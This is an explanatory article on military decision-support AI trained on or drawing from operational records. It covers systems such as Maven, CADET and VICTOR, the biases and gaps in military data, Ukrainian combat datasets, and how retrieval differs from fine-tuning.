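# Military decision-support AI built on real operational data: reliability, accuracy and the risks to soldiers who rely on it

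## What these systems are and where they are used

A military decision-support system is software that gives people information, predictions or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. Armed forces have used such software for decades, for example to pick out aircraft on radar or work out how far a plane can fly on the fuel it has. Newer systems use artificial intelligence, and many of them draw on operational data, which are records produced by real military activity, such as drone video, attack reports, casualty registries, target databases and written accounts of what units learned. The quality of their advice depends on those records and on what the software does with them.

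*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) follows the Red Cross in defining an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person has switched it on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. With decision support, a person still has to choose. Writers on the subject distinguish a human in the loop, who must approve each output, from a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software helps, and they point to many cases in which the software seems to reduce the human's role instead.

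A company commander, who leads perhaps 150 soldiers, might have to reach a river crossing before dawn by either a paved road through a village or a longer track through woods. The commander can ask a chatbot what earlier units reported about similar tracks after rain. Recognition software can mark vehicles in the previous night's drone video of the village, a predictive model can estimate the chance of an ambush on each route, and a planning tool can set out the timings, fuel and expected losses for both. The commander then chooses a route and gives the order. The software fires no weapons, but if it misses two armoured vehicles under the trees, a commander who relies on it could send the soldiers towards them.

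These pieces of advice also depend on one another, so an early error carries through to later advice. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a unit that may take a longer route to avoid detection. The longer route changes when the unit arrives, which changes what it has to do on arrival, and all of this changes how much fuel and ammunition it needs.

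### How a model learns, and what comes out

Older military software, such as the fuel-and-range sum, follows rules that programmers wrote, and the same input always gives the same output. A machine-learning model instead consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for turning an input into an output. Training sets the weights. A program feeds the model an example, compares the output with the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. For a model that recognises vehicles, the right answers are labels that people have drawn on photographs. For a language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, the right answer is mostly the next word of a text that somebody has already written.

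Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on specialised data, such as a few thousand patrol reports, which changes the model's weights. Retrieval works without changing the weights: a search program finds documents relevant to each user's question and gives them to the model along with the question, and the model composes its answer from them. If a record turns out to be wrong, staff can delete it from a retrieval collection, and the model will not draw on it in later answers. After fine-tuning, the error may be anywhere in the weights, so staff cannot simply remove it.

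A model's output can be a paragraph, a probability, a list of routes, or a box around a truck with a score of 0.83. That score can be read as an 83 percent chance of being right only if checks against cases with known answers show that outputs with that score are correct about 83 percent of the time.

### Four kinds of tool

The most useful way to group these tools is by what they give the user. Some answer questions with text, which can read equally well whether or not it is correct. One example is GAMECHANGER, which searches the Pentagon's own policy documents. In June 2026 the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) moved it onto the general chatbot site for all staff.

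Other tools recognise objects in imagery. The Pentagon's Project Maven, for example, uses software that marks possible vehicles, ships or buildings in satellite and drone pictures for an analyst. Such software can miss a real threat or report one that is not there, and setting it to catch more threats usually causes more false alarms.

Prediction tools estimate what will happen, such as an attack on a road next week or the enemy's next move. Deep Green, a project of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), aimed to compute the likely futures of a battle during the battle itself. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates predictions based on physical laws, such as the flight of a shell, from predictions about people. There are no accurate models or directly observed data for predicting what an enemy commander will do, and some of the uncertainty will never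 go away.

Planning tools produce candidate plans, which military staffs call courses of action. The best-documented early planning tool is CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool. Large modern products combine several functions. For example, the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, recognises objects, proposes plans and answers questions.

### From written rules to language models

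Carnegie Group, a Pittsburgh company, began work on CADET in 1996 with US Army money. The software was for the slow and tedious job of turning a commander's outline plan into hundreds of tasks with units, times and routes. Three or four staff officers spend two to eight hours on this job, considering throughout how the enemy would respond.

CADET took in a digital version of the sketch, which typically contained 2 to 20 tasks. It used rules to break each task into smaller ones and to predict the enemy's reaction, then added a counter-move. It found routes, assigned units and times, and estimated losses and fuel use. If a unit ran low on fuel, it added a refuelling task, which also needed a time and place. Kott and colleagues write that CADET took about 20 seconds on an ordinary laptop to produce a plan of up to 500 actions, for a human planner to check and correct.

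*Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) describes a blind comparison between plans made with CADET, a computer planning tool, and plans made by human staffs. Nine serving US officers, mainly colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded plans for five scenarios without knowing whether a computer had helped to make them. Each human plan had taken about 16 person-hours, while each CADET plan had taken a retired officer about 20 minutes to check and lightly edit. CADET's plans received a higher average grade in two scenarios, a lower one in two, and the same in one. That is a respectable result given the time saved, but five scenarios is a small sample, and the officers graded the plans on paper without seeing them carried out.

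CADET relied on rules rather than learning from records. Its designers wanted users to be able to understand those rules and change them in the field without a programmer. The later gains came with a loss, because users cannot understand or change a model with millions of weights in the same way.

Deep Green, which DARPA opened to bidders in 2008, addressed a harder problem than CADET did. One component, Blitzkrieg, was to simulate the futures that a commander's plan might lead to. Another, Crystal Ball, was to rank those futures by likelihood and usefulness and update its assessment as field reports arrived.

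Military AI began learning from operational data on a large scale with Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in April 2017. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more video than analysts could watch. So people labelled objects by hand in 150,000 images by that December, and developers trained recognition models on them. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

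Language models came into this field in 2023, when Palantir published a demonstration in which an analyst typed questions about a battlefield and got back proposed courses of action. CSIS describes the scenario as an illustration of planned features. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, the model made by the AI company Anthropic, onto classified networks. Claude then supplied the Maven Smart System's language functions. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in early 2026 over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Press reports describe US forces still using Claude through Maven in the war with Iran, which began at the end of February.

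### The Maven Smart System and the Iran war

The main screen of the Maven Smart System is a map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Recognition models scan satellite and drone images and put a yellow box around each possible target. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a box, sees which aircraft or other weapons are in the area, and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then picks one, orders the strike and watches the effect, all in one program. A language model lets people ask questions about the data in ordinary English. A former technology chief of the programme has said the model can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections.

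Much of the benefit is in routine work. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement. That may be true, but the figures it offers are for speed and headcount. How often the recognition models are right is measured separately.

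The largest reported use of Maven so far was in the US air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that commanders could have Maven list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. It could then use damage reports to produce new lists within minutes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike and generated courses of action, including which munitions to use. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that Stanley later credited Maven with helping US forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days.

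The 13,000 figure covers the whole campaign. It reflects the pace of US strikes but does not measure how many of the system's suggestions were sound. On the campaign's first day, a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people. It is unclear whether AI played any part.

### How many people use them

According to the Pentagon, Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Every US combatant command has it. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) describes its spread into logistics, force readiness and budgeting. A March memo from the deputy defence secretary sought to make it a programme of record, which brings stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill,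 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Poland signed a deal for it in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). Udinmwen (2026) puts the price at $300 million in *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*.

Far more people use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's site for commercial chatbots. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini, according to CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the department added Grok and ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, on 31 August 2026. Staff may use them with controlled unclassified information, which needs safeguards but is not secret.

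Most of this use is office work. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a person familiar with the military's use of OpenAI's products, who mentioned personnel matters, logistics and contracting. A high user count on GenAI.mil is therefore weak evidence about advice in combat.

Officials' counts of GenAI.mil users do not quite agree. On 22 September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the site, about half a million of them more or less daily, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total. Perhaps Mazol's number was old, since the department had already given the same figure on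 the day it launched ChatGPT Mil. Mazol also said that the department would put the newest commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks, which would bring them much closer to operations.

### Why forces want tools built on their own records

A general language model learns from web pages, books and computer code, which leave out much of what a soldier needs. Armies do not publish their current tactics or the settings of a particular jammer, and what a battalion worked out last month about hiding from drones may exist only in an internal report or a sergeant's memory. Public photo collections likewise contain few thermal images of armoured vehicles seen from above.

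Heavy use of the commercial chatbot ChatGPT Mil does not add to the model's military knowledge, because its users' data stays inside the Pentagon's environment and is not used for training. Defense One reports that Stanley plans to adopt commercial models, customise them with the department's own data, and build special tools where necessary. Semafor's *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (2026) describes one such tool, VICTOR, which is meant to save soldiers from searching through scattered websites and documents. It can answer questions such as how to configure electronic-warfare equipment for a mission.

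The case for training a model on a military's own records is strong but limited. CSET warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, a mismatch known as distribution shift. A model trained on real patrol reports should suffer less from this than one trained only on the internet. But CSET also points out that combat data is scarce, and that sensor locations and enemy deception can skew it. The records of one war also describe one enemy on one kind of terrain. They can supply the knowledge that general models lack only if somebody recorded it correctly.

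## What operational records contain and what they leave out

Soldiers write most records to get something done that day, such as calling a helicopter or ordering a spare part. If the records are used to train a model, this happens much later, and the people training it were usually not present at the events recorded. What a model can learn from a record therefore depends on who made it, when, and for what purpose.

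### The records one bomb leaves behind

Suppose a bomb goes off under a truck in a supply convoy. Within minutes the convoy commander radios the time, the map reference and the number of wounded to the battalion's operations room, where a duty officer types them into an incident report. US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan called these entries SIGACTs, short for "significant activities", and used them to send help and keep headquarters informed. Nearly every entry has a place, a time and a type of event, so a model can learn from thousands of them where and when attacks tend to happen. It will learn much less about why attacks happen, because the duty officer writing the report rarely knows the reason.

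A drone crew watching the road may have filmed the blast, but they may not have planned to keep the video. Ukraine's OCHI system began in 2022 as a screen that showed commanders the video from all nearby drone crews side by side. According to the Indian news site ThePrint, the team behind it started storing the footage only later, when they realised it could serve as a record of the war. Once people have drawn boxes around the vehicles in such footage, they can use it to train a model to recognise trucks from the air.

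After an operation, a platoon discusses what it meant to do, what happened, why, and what to change. If someone writes this discussion up, it becomes an after-action report. These reports give reasons, which incident reports mostly lack, so a language model can use them to explain events as well as count them. But a member of the unit writes them for the people who decide on promotions, and so may have reason to play down the unit's mistakes.

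Weeks or months later, an officer may send a lessons-learned submission to a central office, such as the Center for Army Lessons Learned at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. It typically describes a problem and recommends a change, such as longer gaps between trucks. This format suits a chatbot, which has to match questions with advice. But the recommendation is one officer's judgement, and perhaps no unit has tried it.

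A medic fills in a card for the wounded driver, surgeons keep a chart, and trained staff later code the injuries and treatments into a casualty registry so that doctors can improve care. A model can learn from these records which wounds and treatments go with which outcomes. The main US registry, the Department of Defense Trauma Registry, covers patients who reach a surgical team or hospital. It leaves out soldiers who die before reaching either, so a model trained only on the registry could underestimate the danger of the injuries that kill fastest.

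After repairing a truck, a mechanic logs the mileage, parts and hours of work. The log helps the unit order parts and report how many vehicles are fit for use. With enough logs, a model might predict which engines will fail next month.

### What six captains found in the maintenance logs

Even maintenance logs can contain many errors, though they ought to be the easiest of these records to trust because they are mostly numbers and are not written under fire. *Dirty Data* (Callahan, Canchola and colleagues, 2026) examined the US Army's logs for 4,097 Caterpillar bulldozers, which held 196,516 entries. About 62 percent of the machines had obvious anomalies in their logs, such as mileage that went down. The article also gives a figure of 82 percent, but describes it first as the share of entries that were useless and later as the share of records with anomalous mileage, so the 62 percent is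 easier to interpret.

The labour records were no better. Army mechanics must log their hours, and the Army assesses commanders every quarter on how much of their mechanics' time goes into repairs. In a typical month, more than half of the entries put a job at 0.1 or 0.2 hours (6 or 12 minutes). Most entries were for less than an hour, even for jobs listed in the technical manuals as taking several hours. Some of the short entries may be accurate, but nobody can now tell them from the dummy values that mechanics typed in to meet the logging requirement.

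Callahan and colleagues attribute this to incentives. Mechanics gain nothing from taking the time to make an entry accurate, but they get in trouble if an entry is missing. The researchers also point out that a few very large entries offset the many tiny ones, so the totals that commanders see look reasonable. A developer who checked only the totals would accept the data for training.

The captains' remedy is software that helps the person who enters the data. An experimental Army tool called AMAP replaced paper training files for aircraft mechanics with a system that shows them their own progress, warns them of deadlines and catches obvious errors. Its team has used the data it has gathered since 2023 to build a model that predicts how capable a mechanic will become. The captains call the data clean and reliable, but they give no error rates from before and after the switch.

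### Events that never reach the database

Someone reviewing the records can notice an odd mileage figure, but not an event that was never recorded. A convoy that drives over a bomb that fails to explode because its battery is dead reports an uneventful trip. A unit's area also looks peaceful in the database if the unit's radio is broken or if it has stopped reporting gunfire that hurts no one.

In Iraq, the US military's counting rules left most of the violence out of the record. The Iraq Study Group, a panel of senior American politicians and officials, found in its 2006 report that the military had recorded 93 attacks or significant acts of violence on one day that July. A careful review of the reports for the same day found 1,100. The murder of an Iraqi did not necessarily count as an attack, and neither did a roadside bomb or mortar round that hurt no US personnel. A model trained on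 the official count would have learned roughly where Americans were hurt, so it would have been a poor guide to where the bombs were.

Small events are also more likely to be missing from records than large ones. Carpenter, Fuller and Roberts (2013) searched Iraq Body Count, a list compiled largely from press reports, for a sample of fatal incidents from leaked US military reports on Iraq. They found likely matches for about 94 percent of the incidents that killed 20 people or more, but only about 17 percent of those that killed one. Weidmann (2016) checked press-based lists for Afghanistan against the military's own incident data and found that the press was more likely to report an attack where there was mobile phone coverage, so a new phone mast can make a district look more violent. Both comparisons are better evidence of gaps in press reports than in military ones, but many models of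 conflict use the press lists, and a military report also depends on a witness with a way to send it.

Operational records also leave out the outcomes of choices commanders did not make. If a commander takes the long track through the woods and nothing happens, the records contain a safe trip, but not what would have happened on the paved road. Commanders also send strong escorts where they expect trouble, so strong escorts go together with attacks in the records, and a carelessly built model could predict that leaving the escort behind makes a convoy safer.

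Labels add a different kind of error. The person who labels a grey shape in a thermal image as a military truck may be working in an office a year later, with no way to check the object in person. The model is then trained to treat that person's guess as the correct answer. Critics have also found this weakness in Lavender, an Israeli system that rates people as suspected militants. Correct records can also go out of date, and some records are false from the start.

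### Three routes

An example with invented figures shows how these gaps can mislead. A battalion has three routes to a village. Its database shows 100 patrols and 10 attacks on route A, 10 patrols and 2 attacks on route B, and nothing on route C, where no patrol has ever gone.

| Route | Patrols | Attacks | Attacks per patrol | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 10% | 5% to 18% |
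| B | 10 | 2 | 20% | 3% to 56% |
| C | 0 | 0 | unknown | 0% to 100% |

A map that puts a red dot at each attack makes A look most dangerous and C safest. Dividing attacks by patrols reverses the order of A and B, because patrols on B were attacked twice as often. The last column gives a 95 percent confidence interval, a standard measure of how far chance alone could have moved the result, assuming each patrol is a separate trial. B is probably more dangerous than A, but their ranges overlap a good deal, and ten patrols are too few to be sure.

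Route C has no recorded patrols from which to calculate an attack rate, so any number a program gives for it comes from an assumption. One common method adds an imaginary attack and an imaginary safe patrol to every route, so that no route has a total of zero. That puts A at 11 percent, B at 25 percent and C at 50 percent. C now ranks as the most dangerous route instead of the safest, although no one has learned anything new about it. If commanders then avoid C because of that figure, no patrols will go there to collect the data that could correct it.

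Under-reporting can change the ranking again. The recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of attacks that units report. If patrols on A have grown used to being shot at and report only half of the attacks, the true rate on A is 20 percent, the same as on B. The database contains no sign of this, so a developer would have to learn it from the soldiers or from a second source such as drone video or hospital admissions.

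### Vietnam, where the numbers pleased the people who asked for them

The American war in Vietnam had no front line whose movement could show who was winning, so the Pentagon under Defence Secretary Robert McNamara counted enemy dead. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) describes how units exaggerated enemy losses and played down their own to please their superiors. It cites General Douglas Kinnard's book *The War Managers*, in which only 2 percent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure of success.

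Even an honest body count would have misled its users, because it did not measure how determined the Viet Cong were to go on fighting. Better reporting corrects exaggeration, but it cannot fix a count that measures the wrong thing. Gallitelli also cites the writer Jon Krakauer, who argues that the Pentagon went back to counting dead insurgents and completed operations in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Under the Hamlet Evaluation System, which US forces introduced in 1967, American advisers graded more than 12,000 hamlets every month using 18 indicators of security and development. Grades ran from A, for secure, down to E, with a V for hamlets under Viet Cong control. But an adviser might have dozens of hamlets to grade, many of them hard to visit, and often had to take the word of South Vietnamese officials who wanted their districts to look good. At the end of 1967 the system rated the areas where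 about two-thirds of the population lived as relatively secure, a month before communist forces attacked cities and towns across the country in the Tet offensive.

A later version was meant to keep the advisers' optimism out of the grades. Advisers answered factual questions instead of choosing the grade, and a computer combined the answers into a score and rounded it to a letter. Planners used the results in choosing where to bomb, so the rounding helped decide which hamlets were hit. Decades later, the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin compared hamlets that scored just above and just below the rounding thresholds and were nearly alike except for the letter. Their 2018 paper, *Nation Building through Foreign Intervention*, found that bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity.

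### Ukraine's supply of battlefield data

Ukraine now offers other countries more data from a current war than any government before it. Its main platform is Avengers Labs, from the team behind DELTA, the software Ukrainian forces use to follow the battlefield. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, Avengers Labs holds 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aircraft, including the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Most of the frames come from DELTA, and the ministry keeps adding more.

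Foreign access has grown quickly. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that Ukraine announced a data partnership with Germany in April 2026 and, on 24 August, signed an agreement that made Britain the first foreign partner in Avengers Labs. Up to 12 British defence companies can take part, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*. Denmark followed on 18 November. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026) states that partners can train, fine-tune and evaluate models inside the platform but get no direct access to the dataset. This protects the data, but it probably also makes it harder for foreign developers to find wrong labels.

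A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, focuses on aerial targets. Its visual and thermal images cover different weather, times of day and sensor types, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей*, an article in the Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, reports that more than 130 companies have used Dataroom to develop over 1,000 models for intercepting aerial targets, and that in late November the ministry announced that the two platforms would merge.

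*Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports that allies have direct access to more than two million hours of footage, with over five terabytes arriving every day. The ministry's terms contradict the claim of direct access, and the two-million-hour figure is probably old, since Reuters gave the same total for OCHI in December 2024. Labelled data is far scarcer than video. The ministry's 5 million labelled frames would fill only about 56 hours at 25 frames a second. They presumably come from many flights and so are much more varied than 56 hours of continuous film, but most drone footage still has no label. Companies have begun to sell the labelling, and United24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, reports that the American firm Enabled Intelligence has added more than 500,000 hours of labelled Ukrainian combat footage to its library.

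The ministry's own detection system, trained on Avengers data, processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The ministry says the system finds 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time but does not explain how it measured this. Calculating that share requires a count of the targets the system missed, and a tank that neither the software nor any person noticed would be left out of that count. The real share could therefore be lower.

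The training data is also weak on hidden targets. According to United24 Media, the footage shows attacks on soldiers and vehicles, and sometimes their attempts to escape, such as a driver swerving away from a drone. Drone crews film where they expect to find the enemy and attack what they find. The best-camouflaged vehicles are dangerous because they are hard to spot, which also means they are likely to be rare in the footage.

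*Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (Hunder, 2026) reports that he expects the side that has more data and understands it better to gain the advantage. The data's value to an ally depends on where that ally plans to fight. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, said in West Hawaii Today's *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* that the footage was valuable for training to fight Russia, but that American officials and drone makers would rather have data for a war with China in the Pacific than "a lot of footage of Ukrainian fields and forests". The first British product is even further removed from the war in Ukraine. Antoniuk reports that it will help guard a British defence site against protesters and spies, who do not behave much like infantry under attack in Donetsk. The developers will need British data to find out how much of the training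 carries over.

### Units that cannot use the data they have

The US Army has plenty of records but has trouble getting them to the people who need them. Myers (2026) reports in *The Army wants its units to use more data* that many units are not built to use the data the Army wants them to use. Speakers from the Army and industry suggested that AI might move intelligence faster between higher and lower headquarters. Earlier that year, the Army started a trial data centre to handle connection problems and delays for its divisions' small data teams, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Data Operations Center is open for requests* (2026).

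Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who is responsible for the Army's networks, says in an article on the Pentagon's website that commanders have "tons of data" and that the problem is managing it. The bulldozer logs suggest that inaccurate data is also a problem, and a faster connection does not correct a false mileage figure. A unit without people who understand its data is also unlikely to notice that its own reports have stopped arriving, and a model can treat the missing reports as a lack of activity.

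### Simulated data as a substitute

Developers can also generate synthetic data with a program, such as a video-game engine that draws thousands of tanks under trees, or a battle simulation. The labels are exactly right because the program placed every tank. The program can also produce scenes that hardly anyone has filmed, such as a landing on a Pacific island, and run the same convoy down both the paved road and the woodland track, which no real commander can do.

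A simulation is limited to what its makers thought to include. One account in the defence magazine War on the Rocks describes an Army exercise in which the simulated supply data was much simpler than real data. Ammunition was sorted into a few broad groups, with less detail than in the Army's actual system, and the food and fuel figures were so simplified that the staff spent hours making them usable. A planning model trained on such figures would learn an oversimplified picture of military supply. Real records include the smoke, camera shake and incomplete entries that will also be present in the data when the model is used.

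Models that use real data can still fail if the data is poor. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a Finnish doctoral dissertation by a former naval officer, includes a study of sonar images in which the models failed because of poor sensor data. Vasankari also worked on reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, and found that the results were hard to transfer to the real world because both realistic simulators and operational data were lacking. The two shortages are connected because developers need real records to build and check a good simulator.

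Simulation is therefore most useful where there is some real data to check it against, as with a known type of tank in snow. There is little such data for an enemy's choices. A program could simulate a thousand patrols on route C, but the number of ambushes would depend on how many ambushers the programmer had put there.

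## Chatbots and planning assistants that draw on doctrine and lessons learned

Much of an army's knowledge is written in ordinary prose. Doctrine, its official teaching on how to fight, fills manuals of hundreds of pages, and units send in lessons as reports, papers and short notes. A soldier who needs an answer quickly is unlikely to find the right page. Language models handle prose well, so armed forces are trying them for searching this material and, more ambitiously, for writing plans from it.

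The collection keeps growing, and recent titles on a U.S. Army list of lessons-learned publications include a paper on small drones, a report on Israeli military medicine and *Hamas Tactics in Gaza: Lessons for the Urban Defense of Taiwan*. The last applies lessons from one war to a possible war thousands of miles away, and a soldier would want to know that before acting on a single paragraph from it. The U.S. Army's *Transforming Lessons Learned* describes how the Army moved a separate collection of lessons-learned observations, its Quick-Fire datasets, onto the Army Vantage data platform, where software can analyse them.

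### VICTOR

The US Army's Combined Arms Command at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, is developing VICTOR, a phone app that combines a forum with a chatbot. Soldiers post questions and observations on the forum, which is modelled on Reddit, and other soldiers reply. The chatbot, VictorBot, searches the posts, composes an answer and cites the threads it used. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, described a prototype to WIRED in April 2026. IBTimes UK's *US Army Builds First AI Chatbot for Troops* summarises the interview. As an example, Miller said VictorBot could answer a question about electronic warfare, a hard subject, and cite lessons from several units.

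Lieutenant Colonel Jonathan Nielsen, who leads the VICTOR project, told WIRED that brigades repeat one another's mistakes because knowledge stays within each unit. He also expects soldiers to be able to upload pictures and video for VICTOR to analyse. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at CSET and former Pentagon adviser, was more cautious. She thought such tools would be most clearly useful at first in administration and logistics, and that the Army might eventually bring in a large AI company to develop VICTOR further.

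Miller said that an outside firm would run and fine-tune the models, but declined to name it because the contract was not yet public. The firm may be Torch Research, a small Kansas company. ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above* (2026) reprints a notice that on 30 January the Army awarded Torch, the only bidder, a "Victor" software contract worth up to $43.9 million over five years. HigherGov's *W900KK26CA008* (2026), a contract record, links the award to the Combined Arms Command and names the company as Torch.AI. But the award notice had been public for two months when Miller spoke, so he may have meant another firm.

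It is also unclear how much data VICTOR holds. In April, Miller mentioned more than 500 data repositories. In August, Paul Reese, a director at the Combined Arms Center, told a conference that the Army had identified over 1,600 databases of after-action reports, professional papers, doctrine and course materials. He said the Army was starting to load them that week, according to AFCEA's *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* (2026). The 500 may have been used only for the prototype. The number of databases is a poor guide to how much VictorBot can answer, since one may hold ten thousand reports and another a few old slides.

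The first group of soldiers and Army civilians began testing the app in August. At the time, the US Army was aiming to launch it to the whole force in the fall, and Reese said the release would begin in October. There appears to be no public report that the wider launch had happened by early December. The Army's public accounts also give no figure for how often VictorBot's answers are right.

Reese described two more uses for VICTOR. Soldiers would build a profile on their phones, so someone stationed in Alaska would get advice on flying drones there, and different advice after a transfer to the jungle. This could spare soldiers a lot of irrelevant text if the profile is up to date. VICTOR would also alert the Army when a large share of the force was departing from doctrine, which might mean the doctrine needed changing. That share will be hard to estimate from observations that soldiers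 choose to send in, because a unit that follows the manual without trouble has little reason to write about it.

### What "trained on real missions" can mean

Press reports often describe VICTOR as a model trained on real operations. Semafor, for instance, wrote that the Army had trained it on internal information from the wars in Ukraine and Iran. In everyday use, "trained" could mean either that developers fine-tuned the model on reports from those wars or that they stored the reports in a collection the system searches, which would leave the model unchanged.

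The public descriptions of VICTOR mostly fit a retrieval system. VictorBot cites specific threads, and the Army describes a tool that connects existing systems and gives users "synthesized answers" from them. Miller's remark about the outside firm also suggests some fine-tuning, but he did not specify the training data. The Army's own account does not support press claims that it trained the model on classified data.

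When a chatbot gives a soldier a bad answer, staff can correct the error far more easily if it comes from a report in the chatbot's document collection than if it comes from the model's weights.

### How retrieval works

Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built a retrieval system for image analysts in the Brazilian Air Force, who identify radars, antennas and command posts in reconnaissance photographs by comparing them with a technical manual. They describe the system in enough detail to trace a question through every step.

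The software first splits each document into passages of 1,024 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each passage repeats the last 128 tokens of the one before, so that a sentence on the boundary is whole in at least one of them. For diagrams, one program reads any printed labels and another writes a description, and the software stores both with the surrounding text. Even with the overlap, a search may return a procedure without its warning if the manual gives the warning three pages later.

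A second model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The Brazilian system uses 1,024 numbers per passage. Passages on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions, even when the passages share few words. The software stores each vector with the document's title and page number so it can cite the source.

When an analyst asks a question, the software turns the question into a vector too and compares it with every stored passage. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

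cosine similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

As a simplified example with two-number vectors, suppose a soldier asks how to keep trucks from sinking on a wet track, and the question's vector is (3, 4). A passage about driving through mud has the vector (4, 3), so its score is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A passage about ordering tyres has the vector (5, 0) and scores 15 / (5 × 5) = 0.60, so the mud passage ranks first.

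Cosine similarity measures whether a passage is about the right subject, not whether it is true. "Trucks can use this track after rain" and "trucks cannot use this track after rain" may get very similar vectors. A manual from 2009 can also score as high as its replacement, unless the developers add a rule that favours newer documents.

The Brazilian system takes the 20 best passages and rescores them with a slower model that reads the question and each passage together. This catches finer differences in meaning and technical terms that the first search can miss. The software discards passages below a minimum score and keeps at most five. It then gives the language model these passages, the question, and an instruction to rely on the passages and cite them. The model writes the answer a word or so at a time, as it would any other text. It can still misread a passage, combine two that do not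 belong together, or attach the right citation to the wrong sentence.

Analysts can also change how the system behaves without altering its weights or documents. If they mark an answer as bad and add a comment, the software turns the comment into a standing instruction for later questions. During testing, a reviewer asked for target descriptions in numbered lists, and the model soon began using them. This is convenient for formatting, but a mistaken comment about a radar could also become a standing instruction.

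### How fine-tuning differs

To fine-tune a model, developers collect examples of the text they want it to produce, such as questions about river crossings paired with good answers. They then train the model on these examples much as it was originally trained, but to save computing power, they often freeze the original weights and train a much smaller set of added ones.

*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes three generations of TRACLM, a model the US Army fine-tuned on its own material. Each generation was better at Army tasks than the one before. The work was partly meant to address jargon. In an army, "fires" usually means artillery and missiles, and a general model may not recognize that meaning in a short question.

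Fine-tuning is a less dependable way to teach facts. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) found that a model was slow to learn new facts, and that as it learned them it gave more false answers about things it had previously known. The study used general-knowledge questions and a model that is now old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a current military system. The finding is still a reason to keep recent lessons in a searchable collection and use fine-tuning mainly for vocabulary and format.

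| | Retrieval | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Updating | Staff add a document, and the software can find it once it has indexed it | Developers train the model again and should test it again |
| Deleting a record | Staff delete the document, its passages and any stored copies | Developers usually have to go back to an earlier model and retrain without the record |
| Access control | The software can limit each search to documents that the user may see | Everyone who uses the model uses the same weights, so any user might draw out a restricted fact |
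| Traceability | The software can show which passages it gave the model | There is usually no reliable way to tell which example led to an answer |

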